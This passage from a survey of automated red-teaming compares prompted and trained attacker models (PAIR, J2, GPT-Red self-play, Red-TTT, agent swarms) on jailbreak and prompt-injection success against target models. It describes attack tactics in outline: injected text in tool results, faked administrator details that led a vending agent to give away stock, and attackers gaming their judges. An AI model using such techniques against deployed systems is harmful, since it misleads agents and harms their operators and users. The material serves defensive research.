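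The next cycle begins with a fresh target, but the attacker keeps all its earlier plans, conversations and reviews in its context. This lets it notice habits of its own that it could not see if it started afresh. In one review, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the attacker, noted that it had tended to back off whenever the conversation became promising, and that the target readily discussed technical details. It decided to keep up the pressure and try historical case studies.

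No attacker produced a useful attack against GPT-4o in its first cycle. Success accumulated over later cycles, faster for reasoning models than for the others. Kritz and colleagues conclude that sampling attacks from a J2 attacker with no prior failures is the wrong approach. They didn't run a series of independent first cycles for comparison, but their result makes it unlikely that repeating first attempts would have achieved much. However, part of the later success came from the human-written strategies.

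To choose the number of cycles, the researchers tested five earlier attackers on 50 HarmBench goals. Most needed at least six cycles per strategy to be useful, and more than ten brought diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro eventually succeeded on nearly all the goals, while Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded on at most 20%. GPT-4o would attack, but it wrote poor messages. All five got the same kind of feedback, so its benefit evidently depends on how well the attacker can use it.

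### Long histories and lost goals

A full history takes up a lot of context. Ten J2 cycles of six turns each contain 60 messages and 60 replies, plus the plans and reviews. In GOAT, the target's context was the limiting factor, and Pavlova and colleagues note that the five-turn limit may leave the attacker too few turns to recover from a poor opening.

More text can also distract the attacker. J2's success rate was highest with six turns per conversation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fell with more turns. In the logs, the attackers gradually drifted away from the goal and chatted about something else. A summary saves space but doesn't prevent this. In failed runs of *Reject, Remember, Retry*, the attacker kept changing the subject, and the summary listed the new subject as the productive direction. The researchers suggest tying the summary more closely to the original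 task.

### Repeating one tactic

A language model tends to continue patterns in its context, so a list of similar failed messages can lead it to write another one like them. In the PAIR experiments, performance dropped when the attacker refined a message more than 50 times, because the attacker got stuck in a loop. The researchers settled on 30 separate streams of three steps each, so that the attacker learns from its failures within a stream and starts afresh in the next.

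J2's fresh start with each new strategy has a similar effect. Clearing the context removes useful lessons along with bad habits, so a less drastic approach may be better. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu et al., 2026) describes an attacker that can fix a specific weakness in its message, switch strategy or return to its best attempt so far, guided by a judge that rates each attempt on several dimensions. With ten queries per goal, the attacker averaged a success rate of 89.8% across ten tests on open models, higher than the existing methods in the comparison.

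### Wrong or misleading feedback

An attacker can learn only from failures it detects. Kritz and colleagues used an outside judge because the attacker misclassified failed attempts as successes. These errors are especially harmful in a sequence of attempts, because the attacker stops looking for a better attack or builds on one that never worked. GPT-4o's report is also more useful than a bare verdict, because it lists what a successful answer would have to contain and checks for each item, which shows the attacker what was missing.

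The attacker can still learn to make this judge count failed attempts as successes, so o3 rechecks the successes. o3's instructions include a warning that an attacker may fake a judge's comment.

Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, a conversation on a HarmBench goal was two to five times as likely to succeed later once its score had risen above 20 out of 100, but further increases had little predictive value. Conversations that reached 80 or more without succeeding went on to succeed only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score was between 40 and 60. This is probably in part because the system accepts a new message only if it beats the previous best score. After a score of 90 almost no message does, so the attacker uses its remaining queries on attempts that the system discards.

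## When attack-specific training beats prompting

A prompted attacker loses what it has learned when the program clears its context, because its weights don't change. In attack-specific training, the attacker makes many attempts, a judge scores them, and a training algorithm updates the weights to raise the probability of the kinds of messages that worked. GOAT did well without this training, but the evidence so far gives two reasons for the extra work. Some targets are too hard for a prompted attacker, and a developer who wants to train a more robust model needs an attacker that keeps finding new weaknesses.

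### Four attackers from 2022

At DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, compared four ways of getting a model to write test questions. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was Gopher too. Refusals were not an obstacle, because Gopher was a raw pretrained model that became a chatbot only through a written prompt. The researchers looked for questions that drew offensive replies, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language acted as judge. They produced the questions in four ways:

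1. Zero-shot prompting: the attacker continued a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone".
2. Few-shot prompting: the list already contained five earlier questions, mostly ones that had drawn offensive replies.
3. Supervised training: the researchers fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had worked.
4. Reinforcement learning: they took the fine-tuned attacker and rewarded it for questions whose replies the judge rated as offensive.

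For few-shot prompting, the program weighted each earlier question by e^(10r), where r is the judge's estimated probability that the reply was offensive. A question with an r of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear in the prompt as one with an r of 0.1.

About 3.7% of half a million zero-shot questions drew an offensive reply. Few-shot prompting raised the rate and kept the questions about as varied. Supervised training reached a similar rate with less variety, so fine-tuning the attacker on its successes worked no better than showing it a few of them. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Training had led the attacker to repeatedly ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, because that question drew bad answers.

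The researchers tried to prevent this with the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. The run with the invisible questions used a penalty weight of 0.3. At 0.4, the attacker drew fewer offensive replies, but its questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human attackers.

Prompting was far easier to redirect. To test whether the chatbot gave out phone numbers, Perez and colleagues changed the heading of the list to ask for questions about phone numbers. They say that a new prompt typically took a few minutes to get right. To do the same, the attacker that had learned to ask about invisibility would have needed a new reward and another training run. Of the chatbot's 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number, and some of the numbers belonged to real people.

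### How GPT-Red's self-play works

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, which means that the attacker and a group of defenders learn at the same time. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find better attacks, and these give the defenders harder examples to learn from. Wallace and colleagues describe each round as follows:

1. The program picks a defender and an ordinary task for it, such as searching the web or editing code.
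2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the result of a single tool call, and a harmful goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, then submits one final attack. The program throws away the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by having the wrong format for that tool. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
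5. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program calculates a reward for each side.
7. The training algorithm updates the weights of both models.

The rewards depend on the type of attack. With an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is rewarded if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender has to ignore the injected instruction and still finish the user's task, so it can't succeed by refusing to read anything suspicious. With a direct injection, a program often checks whether the defender broke its instructions, and the rewards are usually zero-sum.

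For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. Two filters stop the attacker from earning easy rewards. One rejects messages that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a translation or similar task, since the user would learn nothing new. The other rejects messages that don't look like a plausible conversation.

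An attacker may still learn to exploit the grading. In one example, the defender's instructions banned emojis and other symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the grading program would count as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly use ambiguous cases like this one, so a high success rate in training can include successes that no developer would worry about.

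Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, dealt with a similar problem at Meta. If the attacker's reward were the opposite of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal, so they instead rewarded the attacker when the defender treated a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. The attacker and defender had separate weights, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request would make an unsafe defender. For Llama 3.1 8B, they had to use an abliterated copy as the attacker because the ordinary model refused to write attacks.

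### Training defenders against different attackers

OpenAI's paper covers a series of small controlled runs and one very large run. In the controlled runs, the attacker started as the internal helpful-only model and the defender as a smaller model from the GPT-5 series, and both trained only on direct prompt injections. In the large run, the final GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained on every type of attack. GPT-Red's success therefore isn't evidence that a helpful-only model makes the best starting point for a trained attacker.

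In the controlled runs, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted attacker, a prompted attacker that could query the defender and refine its message, and an attacker trained by self-play. They measured how well the defenders resisted direct injections from separate tests. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The paper shows the results in a graph but doesn't state the rates.

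Paulus and colleagues made a similar comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 7B as a defender, once against an attacker that was learning to attack and once against one that had learned only to format its output correctly. The table shows the success rates of three fixed collections of jailbreaks against each resulting defender.

| Collection of jailbreaks | Original model | Trained against a fixed attacker | Trained against a learning attacker |
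|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| DAN ("do anything now") | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

Most of the improvement came from simply training against attacks. Using a learning attacker cut the remaining attack success rate by about half on WildJailbreak and a third on DAN, but hardly changed it on HarmBench, where there was little room for improvement.

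OpenAI's controlled runs suggest why a learning attacker helps. The attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. Crude attempts to override the system prompt appeared early, and a stronger type of attack, in which the injected text imitates the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later. An attacker with fixed weights doesn't keep presenting new problems in this way, so the defender has little more to learn from it once it has learned the attacker's habits.

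The attacker also kept its old skills. When Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender, later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones, even against old defenders.

### GPT-Red, GPT-5.5 and human red teamers

GPT-Red's final training run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 production model. OpenAI included some of its usual training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions and writing code.

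The main comparison uses scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection contest in the previous section, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red beat the human red teamers by a wide margin, and it also beat GPT-5.5, even when GPT-5.5 could query the target. Because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, comparing the two models is close to a before-and-after test of the training. GPT-Red tended to query the target more often, but it also did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, so the extra queries don't explain its whole lead.

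Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every way. In this test it received each scenario ready-made, and people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would never generate.

A second comparison shows more clearly when the training helps. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three runs at ten tasks in which they had to make a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak data. They could choose the order of the tasks and apply what they learned on one to the next. With the same number of tokens, GPT-5.5 made about as much progress as GPT-Red on the easy tasks, but it stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Both could learn from their failures in context, so GPT-Red's lead on the hard tasks must come from its training. Ten tasks are too few to say how large the lead would be elsewhere, but a tester whose prompted attacker still makes progress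 probably has little reason to train one.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine business in the company's office by talking to customers, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by adding false details that made its message appear to come from an administrator. GPT-5.5 didn't attempt the same attack, so we don't know whether prompting would have been enough.

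All these tests involve prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on multi-turn conversations, which are GOAT's speciality. The paper doesn't compare GPT-Red with a prompted attacker on either.

### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It ranked the attacks by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also excluded some datasets and all agentic coding from the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89% of the attacks in these tests. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new OpenAI model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. After correcting a grading mistake, the researchers found that none of the attacks people had written for the contest still worked.

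The largest improvement was on attacks that imitate the target's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 wasn't trained against a strong automated attacker, but the two models also differ in many other ways, and OpenAI had been using earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the final GPT-Red.

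The figure of less than 4% also comes from the attacker that supplied the training examples. An attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often. In the Meta study, the Qwen defender resisted most attacks in ordinary language, including those from the attacker it was trained against (11.3% success in ten attempts) and from PAIR (7.2%). GCG, which searches for strings of tokens, succeeded on 25.3% of the goals. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately left such attacks out of the training.

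### Collapse onto one tactic

The 2022 attacker's narrow focus on invisibility is an example of a common problem called mode collapse. A reward based only on success is the same for the hundredth use of a tactic as for the first. Once the attacker finds a tactic that works, training makes it use that tactic more often, which earns more reward, and other tactics become too rare to improve. Such an attacker can have a high success rate and still reveal only one weakness.

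In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender. When the defender's weights were fixed, the attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against others and was more likely to collapse. To fix this, they trained it against many defenders with different strengths. No single tactic works well on all of them, so the attacker has to find out what each one is vulnerable to.

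In one test of this idea, researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants reusable attacks, but suggests that the attacker had tailored its messages instead of relying on one universal trick. An attacker's skill can carry over to a new target even if its old messages don't, as long as it can query the target first.

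Messages from an attacker without attack-specific training can transfer fairly well. In Jailbreak-Zero, Hu and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 27B to attack five open models, then sent the messages that worked on each model to the other four. Against four of the models, between 81% and 89% of these messages worked again. Llama 3 8B was harder to attack, and messages that had worked on three of the other models succeeded against it about 62% of the time. The five models were small or medium-sized, and the researchers kept only messages that had worked five times out of five, so the rates would probably be lower for a strong target.

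The choice of training examples can also prevent collapse. Hu and colleagues trained Gemma on pairs of its own messages. Both messages in a pair were written for the same safety policy, but one had always drawn an unsafe reply from Llama 3.1 8B and the other had often failed to. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights to make the better message in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without needing a separate preference model. They compared several ways of choosing 2,000 pairs per policy.

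| Attacker | Successful messages | Policies above 10% (of 14) | Topics per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 21.1% | 9 | 196 |
| Trained on randomly chosen successes | 56.2% | 13 | 182 |
| Trained on successes without near-duplicates | 52.5% | 12 | 346 |
| The same, plus 1,000 pairs that favour natural wording | 48.4% | 12 | 321 |

Training on randomly selected successful attacks more than doubled the success rate but slightly narrowed the range of topics. Compared with random selection, removing near-duplicates from the training examples lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points and almost doubled the number of topics. The topic count doesn't measure variety in attack methods, and an attacker could use the same trick on many topics. The same judge chose the training examples and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge considers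 unsafe.

### New goals and changing targets

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trained attacker can handle goals it never practised. The NVIDIA team trained Qwen3 8B, an ordinary model with safety training, as the attacker. For each goal, a much larger Qwen model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a checklist of five yes-or-no questions for the judge. The attacker received a goal with one example and one disguise, and wrote a message. The reward was 1 for a successful message, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

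The training goals mostly involved insults, slurs, threats and sexual content. The new goals were more technical, such as getting the target to write malware or code that imports nonexistent software packages.

| Goals | Untrained Qwen3 8B | Trained attacker | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 33.89% | 85% | 51 |
| New | 20.87% | 29.35% | 8 |

The training helped with both sets of goals, but about six times as much with the familiar one. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. A language model with the checklists judged success on the familiar goals, while garak's detectors, which search for specific patterns, judged success on the new ones. For some of the new goals, the automatically written examples no longer matched what the detector was looking for, and both attackers scored zero. Those goals lower the average gain but provide no information about the attackers.

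The result also depends on the version of the attacker. The researchers chose the version in the table for its performance on familiar goals. Another version, trained against a different target, succeeded on 37.8% of attempts at the new goals, about twice the gain of the version in the table. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but performance on some new goals peaked earlier, so more training can make an attacker worse at goals the tester hasn't thought of yet.

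In an earlier trial, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker only to obtain malware, using a detector that checked only whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", which often earned it a full reward for harmless code. They saw little of this when they trained on many goals with a checklist for each. However, the trained models' successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it made training unstable, and some runs failed completely.

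Jailbreak-Zero's attacker generalized better to new goals. Hu and colleagues trained it on nine policies, and its success rate rose two- to fourfold both on those and on five others. Here too, performance on the unfamiliar policies declined beyond 3,000 training examples per policy. Those five policies were closer to the training data than NVIDIA's new goals were, since all 14 policies shared one target and one judge.

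A trained attacker also has to keep up with changes in its target. Over two rounds, Hu and colleagues trained a small Llama model to refuse the attacks that had worked, then attacked it again. The prompted attacker's success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. The trained attacker's rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, even though they retrained it each round on new attacks against the improved target. They didn't report its success rate without this retraining.

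### Training during the attack

All these attackers have fixed weights by the time they start on a goal. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Jailbreak-Zero) trains the attacker while it attacks, which is called test-time training (TTT). In each round, the attacker writes eight messages, the program scores the target's replies, and the training algorithm updates a small set of additional weights. Each goal gets 15 rounds, or 120 messages in total. The program resets the additional weights before the next goal.

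The reward combines a classifier's confidence that the reply fulfils the goal with ratings of how convincing and specific the reply is. The ratings count for less if the message has little to do with the goal. On a hard goal, all eight messages usually fail, so a reward based only on success or failure would give them all the same score, even if some came closer than others.

The update favours the best messages much more strongly than ordinary reinforcement learning does. If message i in a group of n has the reward r_i, its weight in the update is

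A_i = e^(β·r_i) / (e^(β·r_1) + … + e^(β·r_n)) − 1/n.

Training makes a message more likely if its A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. β grows each round. Suppose one of eight messages has a reward of 3, another has 2 and the rest have 0. If β is 1, A_i is +0.48 for the best message and +0.10 for the second-best, so both become more likely. If β is 3, the values are +0.83 and −0.08, so only the best becomes more likely. The attacker therefore learns from any promising message at first and later concentrates on the best one. This suits ASR@k, which requires only one attempt to succeed. Collapse onto one tactic is also less of a problem for an attacker that will soon be reset.

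The researchers tested three attackers based on Qwen2.5 7B. The first had a simple prompt. The second, Jailbreak-R1, had already gone through reinforcement learning on jailbreaks. The third had no attack-specific training but followed a published procedure, ReNeLLM, which rewords the request and places it in a ready-made scenario. The table shows the share of HarmBench goals achieved with 120 messages, first with fixed weights and then with weight updates.

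| Target | Simple prompt | Jailbreak-R1 | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0% → 66.0% | 64.5% → 77.0% | 77.0% → 86.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% → 47.5% | 47.0% → 70.0% | 54.0% → 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.0% → 71.5% | 75.5% → 92.5% | 86.0% → 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% → 44.0% | 58.5% → 76.5% | 56.0% → 70.5% |

On average, the updates raised the success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%. They helped in all 12 cases, including those where the attacker had already been trained. Against Llama 3 8B, the attacker with the simple prompt and fixed weights needed about 17 times as many messages to do as well.

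With fixed weights, Jailbreak-R1 beat the simple prompt on every target, but the untrained attacker with the rewriting procedure beat Jailbreak-R1 on three of the four. Comparing a trained attacker only with a basic prompt can therefore exaggerate what the training achieved. The trained attacker in the Meta study also had mixed results compared with PAIR. Given ten attempts per goal, it succeeded on 55.6% of goals against the original Qwen2.5 7B, ahead of PAIR at 45.0%. Against the original Llama 3.1 8B, it reached only 34.4%, while PAIR reached 42.5%. Unlike PAIR, the trained attacker in this test could not react to the target's replies.

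In the Red-TTT experiments, PAIR did much worse than independent attempts. With the simple prompt, it succeeded on 15% of the goals against Llama 3 8B, compared with 49% for independent sampling. OpenAI found the opposite when its helpful-only model refined its attacks one query at a time. The Red-TTT attacker, Qwen2.5 7B, is a small model from 2024 and may be too weak to learn much from a long history of failures. If so, a stronger attacker that learns better in context might gain less from updating its weights.

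Hu and colleagues counted only attack messages in the budget, but each attempt also involves a second request, in which the target model rates its own reply. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In one configuration, removing the store of good earlier messages or changing the number of rounds lowered the success rate from 66% to between 46% and 50%, about the same as without updates. The classifier that guides the training also decides the final score, but the updated attacker still scored higher when an independent judge was used.

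### What prompting keeps

Prompting is much cheaper than training. Paulus and colleagues used 16 data-centre graphics processors for up to two days to train a pair of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Few organisations could afford a run like GPT-Red's. A prompted attacker needs computing power only for the attack itself. It can also be a closed model such as GPT-5.5, whereas Red-TTT requires an attacker whose weights the tester can change.

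A prompted attacker can take on a new goal as soon as someone describes it, and so can a trained attacker if its training has preserved its ability to follow instructions. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red responds well to examples and general guidance about strategy, so testers can write red-team instructions for a trained attacker too. But the NVIDIA results suggest that a trained attacker's advantage may shrink as the goals differ more from those it was trained on.

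Prompting also makes the attacker model easier to replace. Jailbreak-Zero used the same prompt with Mistral 24B and Qwen2.5 32B in place of Gemma 3 27B, and with no other work, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 99.5% to 93.0% and 94.0%, respectively. If a better model comes out, a tester can use it as the attacker the same day. With a trained attacker, the developer has to repeat the training on the new model.

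## How the choice of attacker changes measured success

In the Jailbreak-Zero experiments, replacing Vicuna 13B with Gemma 3 27B as the attacker raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 30.5% to 96.0%, with the same goals and instructions. Comparing only two attackers can't show what caused the increase, because Gemma is newer, larger and more capable than Vicuna and was trained differently. Panfilov and colleagues looked for a general pattern among many more models.

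### More than 600 pairs of models

The study pairs the 22 unlocked attackers mentioned earlier with 29 targets. It uses the first 50 goals in HarmBench and four attack methods, all of which imitate a human red teamer by having a language model write the messages. The first version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 pairs. The revised version, from February 2026, covers more than 600 and replaces "laws" with "trends" in the title.

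With only fifty goals per attacker-target pair, chance alone will often move the measured success rate of an attacker whose true rate is 30% up or down by six or seven points. A small difference between two attackers on one target is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but a pattern across hundreds of pairs is much more reliable. More capable attackers generally succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

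### The capability-gap curve

To put a number on this, Panfilov and colleagues compare the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They define the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A score of 0.50 has a logit of 0, and a score of 0.80, which means four right answers for every wrong one, has a logit of 1.39. The gap is positive if the attacker is the more capable model and negative if the target is.

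Taking logits gives more weight to differences near the top of the scale. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the logit, while going from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.81. This seems reasonable, since a model that improves from 0.80 to 0.90 has halved its errors.

For each target, the researchers then fit a straight line:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b.

The slope k describes how quickly success rises with the attacker's ability. The constant b determines the success rate of an attacker exactly as capable as the target. Such an attacker succeeds on half the goals if b is 0, and on fewer if b is negative. When success is plotted as a percentage, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

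The median slope across the targets was 1.73. If a target scores 0.80 and the attacker scores 0.62, as Qwen2.5 72B did after unlocking, the gap is 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 gives −1.55, so the attacker's odds of success are about a fifth (e^(−1.55)) of the odds for an attacker that also scores 0.80. The difference in percentage points depends on b, so the table applies the median slope to two invented targets. Both score 0.80, but one resists attacks better.

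| Attacker's score after unlocking | Gap | ASR, more robust target (b = −0.8) | ASR, less robust target (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (Vicuna 13B) | −2.48 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.40 (Llama 3.1 8B) | −1.79 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.62 (Qwen2.5 72B) | −0.90 | 9% | 32% |
| 0.80 (as capable as the target) | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.90 (more capable than the target) | 0.81 | 65% | 90% |

Both targets look safe and nearly identical when Vicuna is the attacker, but they differ by 38 points when the attacker is as capable as they are.

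The curve also gives a rough estimate of how much success falls when targets improve and the attacker doesn't. If b stays at 0.8, an attacker that scores 0.62 succeeds on 69% of goals against a target with the same score, 32% against one that scores 0.80 and 10% against one that scores 0.90. Panfilov and colleagues warn that this may happen to human red teamers, whose ability doesn't rise with every new model. A developer with a helpful-only version of its newest model can keep the capability gap between attacker and target close to zero. Outside testers usually can't do this unless the open models they use are about as capable as the target.

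### Early Llama models and the limits of the gap

The fit for a single target can't show that the gap itself between attacker and target matters. The target's score is the same in every pairing, so subtracting its logit shifts all the attackers along the axis by the same amount, and a line based on the attacker's logit alone would fit exactly as well. Evidence that the target's ability matters has to come from comparing targets, which also differ in how their developers trained them to refuse.

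Early Llama models were outliers in the study, and in other experiments they resisted attacks better than their modest ability would suggest. Llama 2 7B had a lower ASR@10 against GOAT than GPT-4 Turbo did, although its shorter conversations may have helped. Meta's refusal training is a likely reason, since even a weak model can learn to refuse a wide range of requests, as Anthropic's researchers found in 2022. The gap is therefore a better predictor of how different attackers will do against one target than of how one attacker will do against different targets.

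MMLU-Pro may also be too easy a test to separate the strongest models. At the median slope, an attacker that scores 0.90 instead of 0.88 has predicted odds of success about 43% higher, while going from 0.50 to 0.52 raises the odds by only 15%. If several models score around 0.90, small errors in their scores produce large errors in the forecast.

### Why the correlation doesn't prove a cause

Attackers that score higher on MMLU-Pro also tend to be larger and newer, follow long instructions more reliably, and keep better track of a conversation. Any of these could make them better attackers, even if the knowledge that MMLU-Pro tests made no difference. The researchers compared existing models rather than varying one ability at a time, so they can't separate these explanations.

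The unlocking may also have strengthened the correlation. A very small model might fail because unlocking had damaged it, but its low MMLU-Pro score would appear to explain the failure.

Attack success correlated more strongly with the attacker's scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with its STEM scores. This makes sense if attacking a model resembles persuading a person, because understanding motives and social situations helps more than mathematical skill in inventing a believable reason for a request. Panfilov and colleagues argue that developers should measure and limit their models' ability to persuade and manipulate.

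But a model that is good at psychology is usually good at chemistry too, so the two sets of scores are hard to separate with only 22 attackers. Social-science questions may also depend more on reading and less on calculation, so the scores could measure skill with language rather than insight into people. Researchers could test the explanation by improving only an attacker's social-science knowledge and checking whether it succeeded more often.

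General ability can't be the whole explanation, because attack-specific training made GPT-Red a much better attacker than GPT-5.5, the model it started from.

### The J2 attackers against two targets

Kritz and colleagues compared six attackers, all strong models at the time. Three had reasoning training (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) and three did not (GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). None was helpful-only or unlocked, since the researchers had persuaded each one to take part.

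Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 97.5% of goals against GPT-4o, about the same as experienced human red teamers, but it did worse than o3 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where o3 reached 60.5%. A high success rate against one target therefore doesn't make a model the best attacker against another. GPT-4o was also too easy a target to show which attackers were best, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on only five goals. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even o3 failed on 79 goals, and the J2 attackers did worse than the best of the other attack methods compared.

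Kritz and colleagues examined some of the messages to see what the attackers did well. In one, o3 gave reasons for needing the information, placed the request in a historical setting, used euphemisms and included the kind of detail an expert would know. The researchers note that frontier models are exceptionally good at imitating professionals. Imitating a professional takes technical knowledge as well as social skill, so the example is consistent with the idea that persuasion matters, but it doesn't show that STEM knowledge is unimportant.

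The researchers gave each attacker the number of turns per conversation that had worked best in earlier trials, so the number was not the same for all of them. This is a fair way to measure each model's best performance, but the results also reflect how well the researchers tuned each attacker.

Persuasion may also have worked better on some attackers than on others. The researchers think that writing a separate persuasion conversation for each model might bring out more of its skill, especially for GPT models, and they describe their results as a lower bound. A gap of a few points between two J2 attackers could therefore reflect differences in refusal training rather than in ability to attack.

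### A swarm of agents with different models

The strongest models are now far more capable than any of these attackers. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared newer attackers in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They studied prompt injection and chose goals that are harmless in themselves.

Each of the 100 scenarios gives the target an ordinary task and tools from two unrelated areas. In one, a user wants to book a tutoring session, and the target also has a tool for recording health data. The attacker can add text to the result of the last booking step. It succeeds if the target's next action is to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate, which the user didn't ask for. A program compares the tool call with the intended one and counts a success only if the two match almost exactly, so the score doesn't depend on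 a judge model.

The researchers chose harmless goals because a target might fall for an injection but know enough about security to refuse a dangerous action, which would hide its failure to ignore the instruction. Harmless goals probably also make an attacker with refusal training less likely to refuse, since it has less reason to object to recording a heart rate than to stealing a password.

The attack uses 16 copies of the attacker model, working in eight teams of two. Each copy can test up to 20 drafts on the target, for a maximum of 320. The copies can share notes and see which drafts have scored best so far. Each team starts with a strategy from a collection that the researchers built by attacking an older Gemini model.

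The table shows the success rate within the first 150 queries for four attackers from Google's Gemini family. The researchers turned off the separate defences that normally surround the Gemini models.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
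| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Average | 57.9% | 57.9% | 61.3% | 76.9% |

The three Flash models did about equally well as attackers, and Gemini 4 Argon was far ahead of them. Its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash was 39 points against two of the targets but only 2 points against Kimi K3, where attacks almost always succeeded and a better attacker had little room to improve. The lead was more even across targets when measured in odds. Argon multiplied the odds of success by about five against Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by four against Gemini 3.6 Flash, where its lead in points was only 8. An S-shaped curve like the one in the capability-gap study would predict roughly this pattern, although Kurakin and colleagues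 did not fit one.

Every Flash model scored 0% against Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon succeeded against a copy of itself in 13% of the scenarios, and in 34% when it could use all 320 queries. A tester with only the Flash models could have wrongly concluded that prompt injection no longer worked on Argon.

The three open targets show again that the capability gap alone can't predict success. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do well on standard capability tests, yet even the weakest attacker in the table succeeded against each of them in more than 90% of the scenarios. Developers have to train a model to ignore instructions in tool results, and general ability doesn't seem to be a substitute.

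### What made Gemini 4 Argon a better attacker

Kurakin and colleagues also tried the three open models as attackers. The next table shows each model's results alongside its score on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can find and exploit software flaws.

| Attacker | Success against Gemini 3.6 Flash | Success against Gemini 4 Argon | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83% | 0.9% | 22.3% |
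| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85% | 0% | 24.7% |
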